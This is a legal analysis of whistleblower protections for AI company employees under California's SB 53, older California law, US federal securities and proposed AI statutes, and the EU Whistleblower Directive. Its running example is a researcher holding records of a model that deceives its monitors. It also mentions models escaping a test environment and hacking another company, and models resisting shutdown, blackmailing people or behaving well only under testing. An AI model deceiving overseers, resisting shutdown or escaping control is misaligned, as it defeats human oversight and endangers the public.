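Section 1107.1(a) of the Labor Code, which SB 53 created, protects only covered employees. Section 1107.1(j) preserves other employees' right to report violations of SB 53 under an older law, section 1102.5. That law, which Shouse Law Group reproduces in full, protects any employee with reasonable cause to believe that their information shows a violation of a statute or regulation. Together, these sections protect any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, but only covered employees are protected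 when they report a danger that breaks no law.

The table shows whether either statute stops an employer from punishing someone for a report.

| Who reports, and what | To her manager | To the Attorney General or a federal authority | To another state agency | To a safety nonprofit or newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee, catastrophic danger | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Covered employee, lawbreaking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
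| Other employee, danger but no lawbreaking | No | No | No | No |
| Other employee, lawbreaking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contractor, anything | No | No | No | No |

The third row means that an engineer without risk duties who tells her own boss that a model is dangerous has no protection under either statute unless she reasonably believes that someone broke a law.

That matters less than it would have in 2025, because SB 53 made more conduct unlawful. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer must also follow its own published framework, so an engineer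 on the payments team who learns that her company skipped a test the framework promised can report it.

She has less protection than a covered employee if the test report contains trade secrets, as it may well do, because section 1102.5 doesn't stop employers from enforcing trade secret confidentiality. Section 1107.1 has no such exception. But section 1102.5 forbids employers to punish a whistleblower's relatives, and SB 53's own rules do not. The Institute for Law & AI considers that gap a strong deterrent to whistleblowing in the Bay Area, where spouses often both work in AI. A couple at the same company would be safer if the report concerned lawbreaking, because section 1102.5 would then apply.

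### What the company must do

A frontier developer must give covered employees clear notice of their rights. It can display a notice at every workplace, give new staff an equivalent one and periodically send one to remote workers. Alternatively, it can write to each covered employee at least once a year and get an acknowledgement. A company that does this properly will have a list of the people it considers covered, and someone who receives no notice has reason to ask why.

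A large developer must also provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. A covered employee may use it if she believes in good faith that her information shows a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the transparency act. The company must update her every month on its investigation and its response. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any she has accused.

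This addresses some of the distrust of internal reporting that staff have expressed, because a manager can't quietly drop a report that the board will see within three months. But the statute doesn't define "reasonable", and the Institute for Law & AI warns that a company could let its own lawyers run the channel. The law also doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify who wrote a report, which may be easy if only a few people saw the finding.

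Employees also need only good faith to use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe", a stricter test. An employee who sincerely but unreasonably thinks a model is dangerous may file a report, but section 1107.1 gives her no claim if the company identifies her and fires her. *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, a guide for employers and staff, explains that under the older statute an employee needn't be right and her motive doesn't matter, as long as her belief was objectively reasonable. A court would probably read the same words in SB 53 the same way.

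SB 53's ban on company rules that stop covered employees from reporting also applies to contracts, so a confidentiality agreement like the one in OpenAI's 2024 exit papers could not lawfully keep a covered employee from going to the Attorney General. The statute refers only to an "employee", though, so it is less clear how it applies to someone who speaks up after leaving.

### What happens if the company retaliates

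An employee who sues must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment, even if it was not the main reason. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons. That is a higher standard of proof than civil defendants usually face, which helps employees because employers rarely write down that they fired someone for reporting.

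She can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could keep her in her job while the case continues. The judge must consider whether refusing it would deter her colleagues from reporting, and the company can't suspend the order by appealing. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees. These remedies are in addition to those under other laws. The guide to section 1102.5 lists reinstatement, back pay and damages for emotional distress, plus punitive damages in the worst cases.

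Section 1102.5 sets a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, payable to the employee. That is about ten minutes of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under SB 53. Damages would worry a company more, because an AI researcher's lost pay can be large, but a lawsuit is slow.

### The researcher's three choices

Suppose the San Francisco researcher takes her records of a deceptive model to the Attorney General. She is almost certainly a covered employee, because she tests for the kind of deception that the law lists as a critical safety incident.

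Her report must then concern a subject the law covers. If that subject is a danger, she must have reasonable cause to believe that the deception creates a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe, most plausibly because the model could evade its developer's control. A log showing that a model lied to its monitors doesn't obviously mean that more than 50 people might die. She would need to explain what the model could do if nobody was watching it, and colleagues might reasonably disagree.

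She could instead show that the company broke the law by ignoring its framework, misleading the public or failing to report an incident. If the model deceived its monitors while doing ordinary work inside the company, and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company had 15 days to report it. But the law's definition of an incident excludes deception found in a test designed to provoke it. This is a big exclusion, because such tests probably produce many of the most alarming findings. A careful report would give both grounds.

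She might also report to the wrong office. The Office of Emergency Services has a portal where members of the public and developers can report critical safety incidents confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. As a government agency, it can receive reports of lawbreaking under section 1102.5, but it isn't on SB 53's list of recipients for reports of danger. The list includes any "federal authority", which may or may not include a member of Congress, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. The same article says it is unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the country's. It fairly clearly means California's, because the law requires the Attorney General to send the state Legislature and Governor a yearly summary of these reports.

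If an insider uses the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, the state must keep her identity confidential during the initial review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators. Her report is also exempt from public records requests. The Attorney General may share it with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. The Attorney General can sue if the company has broken the transparency act. If the model is dangerous but nobody has broken a law, the Institute for Law & AI sees no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene.

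Her next option is to send the records to the private safety organisation, but neither statute protects her if she does. The organisation is not a government body, and its staff are not her colleagues, even if her employer gives them access to its systems. Unless the company has authorised the contact, it can dismiss her for sending the records. The organisation's experts might understand the finding better than anyone in the Attorney General's office, but their expertise does not give her legal protection.

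SB 53 does not protect an employee who leaks to a newspaper, even if the danger is imminent or she has already reported to the Attorney General, waited and seen nothing happen. Going to both could weaken her case. If the company fired her after learning of both disclosures, it could argue that it would have fired her for the leak alone. She would lose if the judge found the evidence for this clear and convincing.

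### The argument over the compromise

The bill changed a lot before it became law. An early draft protected "an employee" who reported critical risks, not only risk staff, according to a summary by LegiPlex, a legislation tracker. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the threshold at more than 100 deaths. Legislators later lowered the threshold, narrowed the group of employees and, in September 2025, removed contractors. The committee noted that this would leave outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, without protection.

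Critics object most to these limits. KALW's *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short* (2026), a radio interview with a San Francisco Public Press reporter, described internet freedom advocates' view that lawmakers had weakened the law until it no longer protected whistleblowers effectively. That goes too far, since staff have more protection than they had in 2025. The complaint that the law excludes contractors is harder to dismiss, because developers often use them for safety tests. National Law Review's *California's 2027 Employment Laws* (2026) describes a new state law on reporting misconduct by lawyers that does protect contractors, as well as vendors and former employees.

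The Institute for Law & AI criticised the threshold of more than 50 casualties as unprecedented and hard to calculate, and noted that a risk of 49 deaths appears not to qualify. The threshold probably isn't the main obstacle for the findings most likely to alarm an insider, such as a model that can help make a pathogen or escape its developer's control, because the feared harm would be far larger. The definition's other conditions exclude more. If a person directs a model to attack hospital computers, the cyberattack falls outside the definition however many patients die. A model that kills hundreds of people in separate accidents would not meet the "single incident" test either.

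The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations criticized the bill from the other side. They told the committee that existing law already protected AI staff who reported illegal acts, and that illegality was a clear standard, whereas researchers often disagree about what is risky and a phrase like "specific and substantial danger" is subjective. They have a point, since a company could face a lawsuit because a judge found one side of a scientific dispute reasonable. The high threshold partly addresses this problem by limiting such disputes to the gravest risks.

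Governor Newsom's expert group had suggested that lawmakers consider protecting a wider range of reports than SB 53 does, perhaps using a "good faith" standard. In a passage the committee quotes, the group reasoned that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework now breaks the law, but lawmakers applied the good-faith standard only to the internal channel. In *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI had complained that a draft of the group's report didn't mention section 1102.5, so readers could not tell what protection was missing.

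Supporters saw the bill as a first step. Anthropic praised its "clear whistleblower protections", and Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* said that the law "moves the ball forward" in an industry with few safeguards of its own. Leaving out the press is also defensible, because a state office can receive a dangerous technical detail without publishing it, and a newspaper might not recognise which details are dangerous. But this defence assumes that the office can understand the finding and act on it. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that both the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services still need specialist expertise.

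SB 53 gives insiders a safer alternative to leaking, which probably leads some to take their findings to officials instead of newspapers. It could also prompt reports from people who would otherwise have stayed silent. Both effects make it more likely that someone outside the company learns of a finding, but the public might hear less.

### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law already goes further than California's in important ways. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, which can be a danger to just one person, even when nobody has broken a law. It therefore protects AI employees who report some risks that California's law doesn't cover.

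New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, matters less for this purpose. The California committee said the version New York legislators passed in 2025 protected employees and contractors, with penalties of $10,000 for each whistleblower violation. The bill was then awaiting the governor's decision, so the final act may differ.

Illinois is similar to New York. Since January 2025, its general Whistleblower Act has protected employees who report, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Staff there would have that protection regardless of what SB 315, the state's measure on frontier models, adds.

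### Enforcement in 2026

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, and his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) asked anyone with information about the July incident or similar ones to contact the office. Section 1102.5 would protect an OpenAI employee who responded if she reasonably believed that her information showed a violation of law.

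Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Both are old, general legal claims. SB 53 might have been hard to apply to the attack itself, because a hack that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion of damage is a critical safety incident only if it fits one of the narrower categories, such as deception of the developer.

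No employee's retaliation suit under SB 53 seems to have made the news so far. To win one, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn would have to show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, but the public dispute is about contact with an outside researcher.

The Attorney General's yearly summaries, due from 2027, will include only reports from covered employees. They will omit reports that other staff make under section 1102.5, so even accurate summaries will undercount staff reports. A total of zero would be as hard to interpret as a year without leaks.

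SB 53 also has limits that California can't remove. It doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* notes that President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. It also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, so a researcher testing a model for the Pentagon may have less protection than a colleague testing the commercial version.

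## What US federal law protects

No general federal law protects employees of private companies who report danger or wrongdoing. Congress has passed separate statutes for particular industries and subjects, often after a disaster or scandal. Nuclear plant engineers and aircraft mechanics have such a statute, but AI researchers don't, as Smulison notes in *The Future of AI Regulation*, an article for the National Whistleblower Center, which lobbies for such laws.

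Copying the mechanics' statute wouldn't fully solve the problem. A mechanic who reports a cracked part can usually name the aviation rule the airline broke, but Congress has set few rules on how companies must test AI models. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help the signatories of the 2024 open letter because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

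Federal employees are better protected. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most of them when they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law, and sometimes even when they tell the press. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that the government was cancelling marshals' overnight missions. The government fired him, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour because no statute specifically forbade the disclosure. A government scientist who tests AI models couldn't rely on the Act to publish a company's test records, because a separate law makes it a crime for federal staff to reveal trade secrets.

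### Reports about fraud on investors

The federal laws most likely to help AI staff were written to protect investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, applies mainly to publicly traded companies and their subsidiaries. It protects an employee who reports company conduct that she reasonably believes is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a violation of an SEC rule. She can report it to a supervisor, a colleague with the power to investigate, a federal agency or a member of Congress.

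If the company retaliates, she has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and she can go to federal court if the department takes more than 180 days to decide. The burden of proof is the same as under SB 53. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that she doesn't have to prove that her employer intended to retaliate. She can win back her job, her lost pay and her legal costs, and a contract can't require her to waive these rights or take the dispute to private arbitration.

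The Sarbanes-Oxley Act doesn't protect leaks to the press. Boeing fired two auditors who told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against the auditors because newspapers aren't among the recipients the act lists for protected reports.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies, which can commit securities fraud by lying to their investors. It offers double back pay and a direct route to court, but only to people who report to the SEC. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court rejected a Dodd-Frank claim by a man who had complained only to his managers. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what the government collects when penalties exceed $1 million, and they can report anonymously through a lawyer. In 2023 it paid one person almost $279 million, enough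 to compensate even an AI researcher for a lost career, but most people who send tips get nothing.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. That is why the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements went to the SEC. According to Transformer, OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. But in 2023 the agency fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over exit papers that made staff give up any whistleblower award, even though the papers let them report to the SEC. OpenAI's 2024 release agreement contained rather similar waivers. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could easily pay many fines of that size, though.

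Staff whose company sells to the government have another route. The False Claims Act lets a person sue on the government's behalf over fraud and keep part of the money recovered (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). If a developer told the Pentagon that a model had passed a safety test it had failed, an employee might have a case.

### What changed when Anthropic listed

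Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Google DeepMind's staff already worked for a subsidiary of a listed company, and xAI's staff have done so since its owner, SpaceX, listed in June.

Anthropic's listing brought its staff under Sarbanes-Oxley. Previously, an employee who thought the company was misleading investors had to go to the SEC to get federal protection. Now she can raise the concern with her manager and have a claim if the company punishes her for it. This helps an employee with a safety finding only if the finding concerns investors, which depends partly on what the company has told them.

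Anthropic's public prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These include models that "resist shutdown" or blackmail people to stay in operation. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story, quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious safety incident involving any company's frontier AI could lead to public backlash and regulation that "could adversely affect our business". After that warning, Anthropic would find it hard to argue that such incidents don't matter to shareholders.

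In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A result that forced a company to shelve its best model would almost certainly qualify, because customers pay for new models, but a strange result in one test might not. Companies don't have to publish every material fact as soon as they learn it. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't violate the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, though a company can violate it by leaving out a fact if the omission makes another statement misleading.

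A company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already come true. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed the private data of people who used Google+, its social network. An internal memo warned that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators, and Alphabet, Google's parent, told investors in its next quarterly report that its risks had not materially changed. Shareholders sued after the press revealed the flaw. An appeals court let the case go ahead in 2021, partly because companies can mislead investors in this way, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. An AI company could have the same problem if it warned that its models might escape their controls when its staff had records of one doing so.

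The more a prospectus discloses, the harder it is for a finding to contradict it. Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, which Reuters reviewed in September, warned that models' awareness of being tested limited the company's ability to assess their safety. An investor who had read that would find it hard to claim surprise if a model behaved well only during tests. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the public version played down the danger "quite a lot". Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, has put the chance that AI kills humans within a decade at more than 10%. The State of AI, a commentary on the technology industry, argued before the filing that a senior researcher's public estimate could become a problem for a prospectus that underplayed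 the risk. It also pointed out that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial. Competent lawyers could disagree about whether extinction is the most material risk a company could disclose or does not belong in a prospectus at all.

Executives' promises could also connect a safety finding to investors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that on the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to pace the training and deployment of models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". An employee with records showing that the company had released a model despite its own doubts about safety could argue that this promise misled investors. The argument might fail, since courts often treat broad assurances as optimism that no sensible investor relies on. To be protected, though, she would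 need only to reasonably believe there was a violation, not to prove fraud.

A stock market listing also creates new risks for her. Someone may commit insider trading by selling shares while she knows of an alarming, unpublished finding, or by passing the finding to a trader in return for a benefit. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), the Supreme Court cleared a stock analyst because his source, a former officer of an insurance company, had wanted to expose a fraud and gained nothing by it. A researcher who wants to warn the public and holds no short position would probably be in a similar situation, but she may not want to rely on that.

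Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, before they can sell all the shares they want to, although staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. After the wait, people can sell without being invited to a tender offer, so the company has less power over them. If cashing out makes staff bolder, more of them will be free to speak from the middle of 2027. But someone who has just seen an alarming result may not be able to sell lawfully until it is public, by which time her shares may be worth less.

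Shareholders would have little power to act on what an insider told them. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold one special share with 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, and a trust elects four of the seven directors. New investors can sue the company or sell their shares but can't outvote the founders.

### Taking the documents

A company can also sue an employee for disclosing its secrets, even if it can't fire her for making a report. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects her from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects her if she includes secrets in a court filing made under seal.

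Employers are supposed to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't can still sue under the act, but it can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee.

Suppose the San Francisco researcher sends the California Attorney General records of a dangerous model whose developer has broken no law. SB 53 protects her job, but the federal immunity doesn't seem to cover the trade secrets in the records, because it applies to reports of a suspected "violation of law". She could reduce the risk by describing the danger without the technical method, or by explaining why she suspects a violation. The immunity provision doesn't mention claims for breach of contract, although courts have often refused to enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who reported a crime to the authorities. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to a newspaper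 or a private safety organisation, or in a public post.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, with two other Republicans and three Democrats, introduced a bill that would close part of the gap. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines employers to include almost any business that pays someone to work, so it would apply to a hospital using AI as well as the company that built the model.

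The bill covers reports of two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire the most advanced AI. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The second part of this definition would help someone whose employer has broken no law, and it sets no minimum number of deaths.

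The violation to report, though, is the company's failure to respond to the danger. When the researcher first discovers that a model is deceiving its monitors, the company hasn't yet had time to respond. On a strict reading, her first email to her manager would describe a danger but no violation, so the bill might not protect her for sending it. A court would probably read the bill more generously, since it protects anyone who reasonably believes there is a violation and is plainly meant to encourage internal reports. A lawyer might still advise her to record when she told her managers and what they did next. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the requirement as good faith, but the bill's wording is "reasonably believes", which is harder to satisfy.

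An insider could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The list doesn't include newspapers, private safety organisations or the public.

If an insider's employer punished her, she would complain to the Department of Labor, and after 180 days without a decision she could ask for a jury trial in federal court. She would usually have up to six years to sue, or three from when she learned the relevant facts. The remedies are reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. She would not receive an award for reporting, which Legal 500 contrasts with the SEC's programme.

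Under the bill, no contract could waive these rights or force a whistleblower into arbitration before she used them. For claims it covers, the bill would have overridden the waiver and the arbitration clause in OpenAI's early 2024 exit agreement. It would not stop a company from forbidding staff to talk to the press, and it contains no immunity for trade secrets. The 2016 trade secret immunity might not protect someone who reports an ignored danger, because it covers reports of suspected lawbreaking and the bill would not make ignoring a danger unlawful, only punishing someone for reporting it.

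### What happened to the bill

S. 1792 went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions. Sen. Chuck Grassley's office publicised a letter from 22 organisations urging the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill. The organisations wrote that insiders' disclosures had often been about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced a matching bill in the House.

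In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. Before a request reaches the floor, senators can tell their party leaders privately that they object. Legal 500 reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending but did not say who or what had stopped it.

Other AI bills failed the same way that autumn. On 16 September Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked a bill by fellow Republican John Kennedy that would have required a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026) reports that a Republican objection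 also stopped a bill by Senator Mark Warner. One senator can easily stop a bill this way, but that doesn't show how a full vote on Grassley's bill would go. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

### Federal law could displace state law

Obernolte also wrote the FRONTIER Act with the Democrat Lori Trahan, and they introduced it in July 2026. The bill would make the developers of the most capable models publish risk plans, report incidents and submit to independent checks. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk".

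The bill grew out of a 269-page draft that would override, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The draft would leave in place state laws that apply to everyone, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

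Federal preemption of state AI laws would probably leave general whistleblower laws in place, including those of New York and Illinois and California's section 1102.5, which protects any employee who reports lawbreaking. SB 53's protection for risk staff is more vulnerable because it applies only to developers of frontier models, even though legislators put it in the Labor Code. Courts might treat it as employment law or as state regulation of AI. If they treated it as AI regulation, an employee could lose her state protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, and federal law would not replace it unless Congress had passed something like Grassley's bill.

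Federal rules would also add to the violations she could report. If her company hid an incident that the FRONTIER Act required it to disclose, section 1102.5 would cover her report, since it protects reports of federal violations too.

Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. Politico reported that her new version would preempt only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). California's whistleblower rules would be much less likely to be preempted under that version. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

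### The Congress that takes office in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. According to Lau and colleagues, they have at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. Grassley's bill has support in both parties, so the change of control doesn't obviously hurt it. But Democrats alone are four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and President Trump, who has called the idea that AI will take over a "hoax", could veto the bill.

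Congressional committees can issue subpoenas without the agreement of the other party or the president. Senator Ed Markey joked that his colleagues would need to "plant new forests" to print all their subpoenas. Democrats and outside groups have signalled that their oversight will include how AI companies disclose safety incidents. It is not settled who will run that oversight, as some incoming committee leaders, wanting to protect their own jurisdiction, have lobbied against a special House panel on AI.

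A congressional committee could obtain a safety finding by subpoena without anyone leaking it, if it knows what to ask for. A company's confidentiality agreement doesn't legally excuse anyone from answering, and committees don't exempt records because they contain trade secrets. A committee may agree to keep a record private, but a member can't be sued for reading it aloud at a hearing.

A frightened employee may welcome a subpoena because she can then truthfully tell her employer that she had no choice but to testify. Congressional committees sometimes subpoena willing witnesses for this reason. A subpoena doesn't make her safe from retaliation, though. Threatening a witness to obstruct an inquiry is a crime, but no general federal statute lets a private employee sue because her company fired her for testifying about a dangerous model.

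### The researcher under federal law

The table shows whether federal whistleblower law would bar the San Francisco researcher's employer from punishing her for disclosing her records of the deceptive model. It leaves out cases of fraud against the government.

| Whom she tells | Listed company, and she reasonably believes it is misleading investors | Private company, same belief | Any company, danger that breaks no law | Any company, ignored danger, if S. 1792 passed |
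|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The SEC | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Another federal agency | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A member of Congress | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A safety nonprofit or newspaper | No | No | No | No |

If an insider's company is publicly traded, her argument that it is misleading investors depends on how the records compare with its public statements. If the company has announced that the model's release is on schedule and that tests found no sign of deception, and the records contradict this, she would have a decent argument to take to her manager, the SEC or a senator. If the company has said nothing about the model, and its prospectus warns that models may deceive their testers, her argument is much weaker, however frightening the records are.

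To be protected, an employee of a private company would need to make the same argument to the SEC, in writing, before her employer retaliated. The agency employs experts on fraud and accounting, and she would have to explain both what the model did and why it matters to investors.

Under Grassley's bill, her report wouldn't have to concern investors. She could show her managers the records and, if they did nothing, go to a regulator or a congressional committee. The contractor who helped her run the test could do the same, although SB 53 doesn't cover him. If she sent the records to a newspaper instead, her employer could still fire her, as it can today.

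## What European Union and United Kingdom law protects

None of the American laws above protects a private employee who gives a safety finding to a newspaper, but European law sometimes does. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that each EU member state must write into its own law. Its main weakness for AI staff is that it covers only breaches of EU law, and an alarming test result may not break any law.

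### Who can report and what they must believe

The Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, trainees, volunteers and the staff of subcontractors. It also covers former staff, job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment, colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation at work because of a report, and anyone who helps the whistleblower make it. The Directive would therefore protect a freelance red-teamer, whom SB 53 leaves out, and a whistleblower's husband who works at the same company.

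To be protected, a person who reports must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the Directive covers it, but they can turn out to be wrong. According to the recitals, which explain the purpose of the articles, motives are irrelevant and reasonable suspicions are enough, but unsubstantiated rumours are not. Member states must penalise people who knowingly report something false.

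A "breach" includes conduct that obeys the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. A report can also concern an attempt to hide a breach, or a breach that is very likely to happen. An employee who learns that her company is about to release a model without legally required safeguards can report this before the release.

### Reporting to the company or an authority

Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel that keeps the reporter's identity confidential. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, give it to an impartial person or department, and tell the reporter within three months of the acknowledgement what they have done or plan to do, and why.

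Each member state must also name authorities to receive reports. These authorities have the same seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback, or six months in justified cases. States must encourage people to report internally first where this could work and carries no risk of retaliation, but they can't require it, so an employee who distrusts her company's lawyers can go directly to an authority.

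Each state decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. Someone who reports anonymously and is later identified has the same protection as someone who signed their name.

### Going straight to the public

The recitals give examples of public disclosure that include posting online and telling the media, elected officials or civil society organisations. A private safety nonprofit would therefore probably count as the public, in the same way as a newspaper. The Directive protects a public disclosure in any of these situations:

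- the person reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action before the deadline;
- the person reasonably believes that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage;
- the person reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or has little prospect of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or because the authority is colluding with the company.

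AI companies release new models every few months, so an employee who wanted to go public would often have to argue that the danger was imminent or manifest rather than wait three months for an authority to respond. She would have a good case if a model had already escaped its developer's control. If an unreleased model had deceived its monitors in one test, she could argue that losing control of such a model would be irreversible. The company could answer that the model was still contained and that nobody had broken a rule. No court seems to have decided such a case about an AI model.

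The Directive also limits how much she can disclose. It protects her only if she reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach. She could probably publish a memo showing that the company had ignored a result, but not the prompts that made the model explain how to grow a pathogen.

Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the Directive for AI staff, say member states have implemented its rules on public disclosure differently, often with restrictions that make going public a last resort. Koch founded AIWI, the nonprofit behind the survey of AI employees.

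### What happens if the company retaliates

The Directive's definition of retaliation covers dismissal, demotion, bad references, ostracism, damage to someone's reputation on social media and blacklisting across an industry. Blacklisting is a serious threat to AI researchers because few companies train frontier models.

In court, the employee must show that she made a protected report and suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". An employer can still win if it has good evidence of an unrelated reason. SB 53 shifts less of the burden of proof to the employer, because the employee must first show that her report contributed to the punishment.

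Neither a contract nor a private arbitration agreement can remove these rights. The Directive also protects an insider from being sued for breach of confidentiality or disclosure of trade secrets if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary. She isn't liable for how she got the documents either, unless getting them was itself a crime. She is probably safe if she copied a file she was allowed to open, but not if she hacked into a colleague's account.

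None of this applies to classified information, because the Directive leaves national and EU secrecy rules in place. If a government had lawfully classified the test records, an employee who published them couldn't use the Directive as a defence.

### How the AI Act came under the Directive

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, relies on the Directive instead of setting its own whistleblower rules. Article 87 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. Before this took effect on 2 August 2026, an insider had to fit an AI concern into a subject the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

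The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, days before Article 87 took effect, mainly to give companies more time to meet the rules on high-risk AI systems. The amendments seem to have left Article 87 unchanged. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, they didn't change the start date of any obligation they didn't specifically address. The day after Article 87 took effect, the European Commission told people who work with AI providers that they could report possible violations, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

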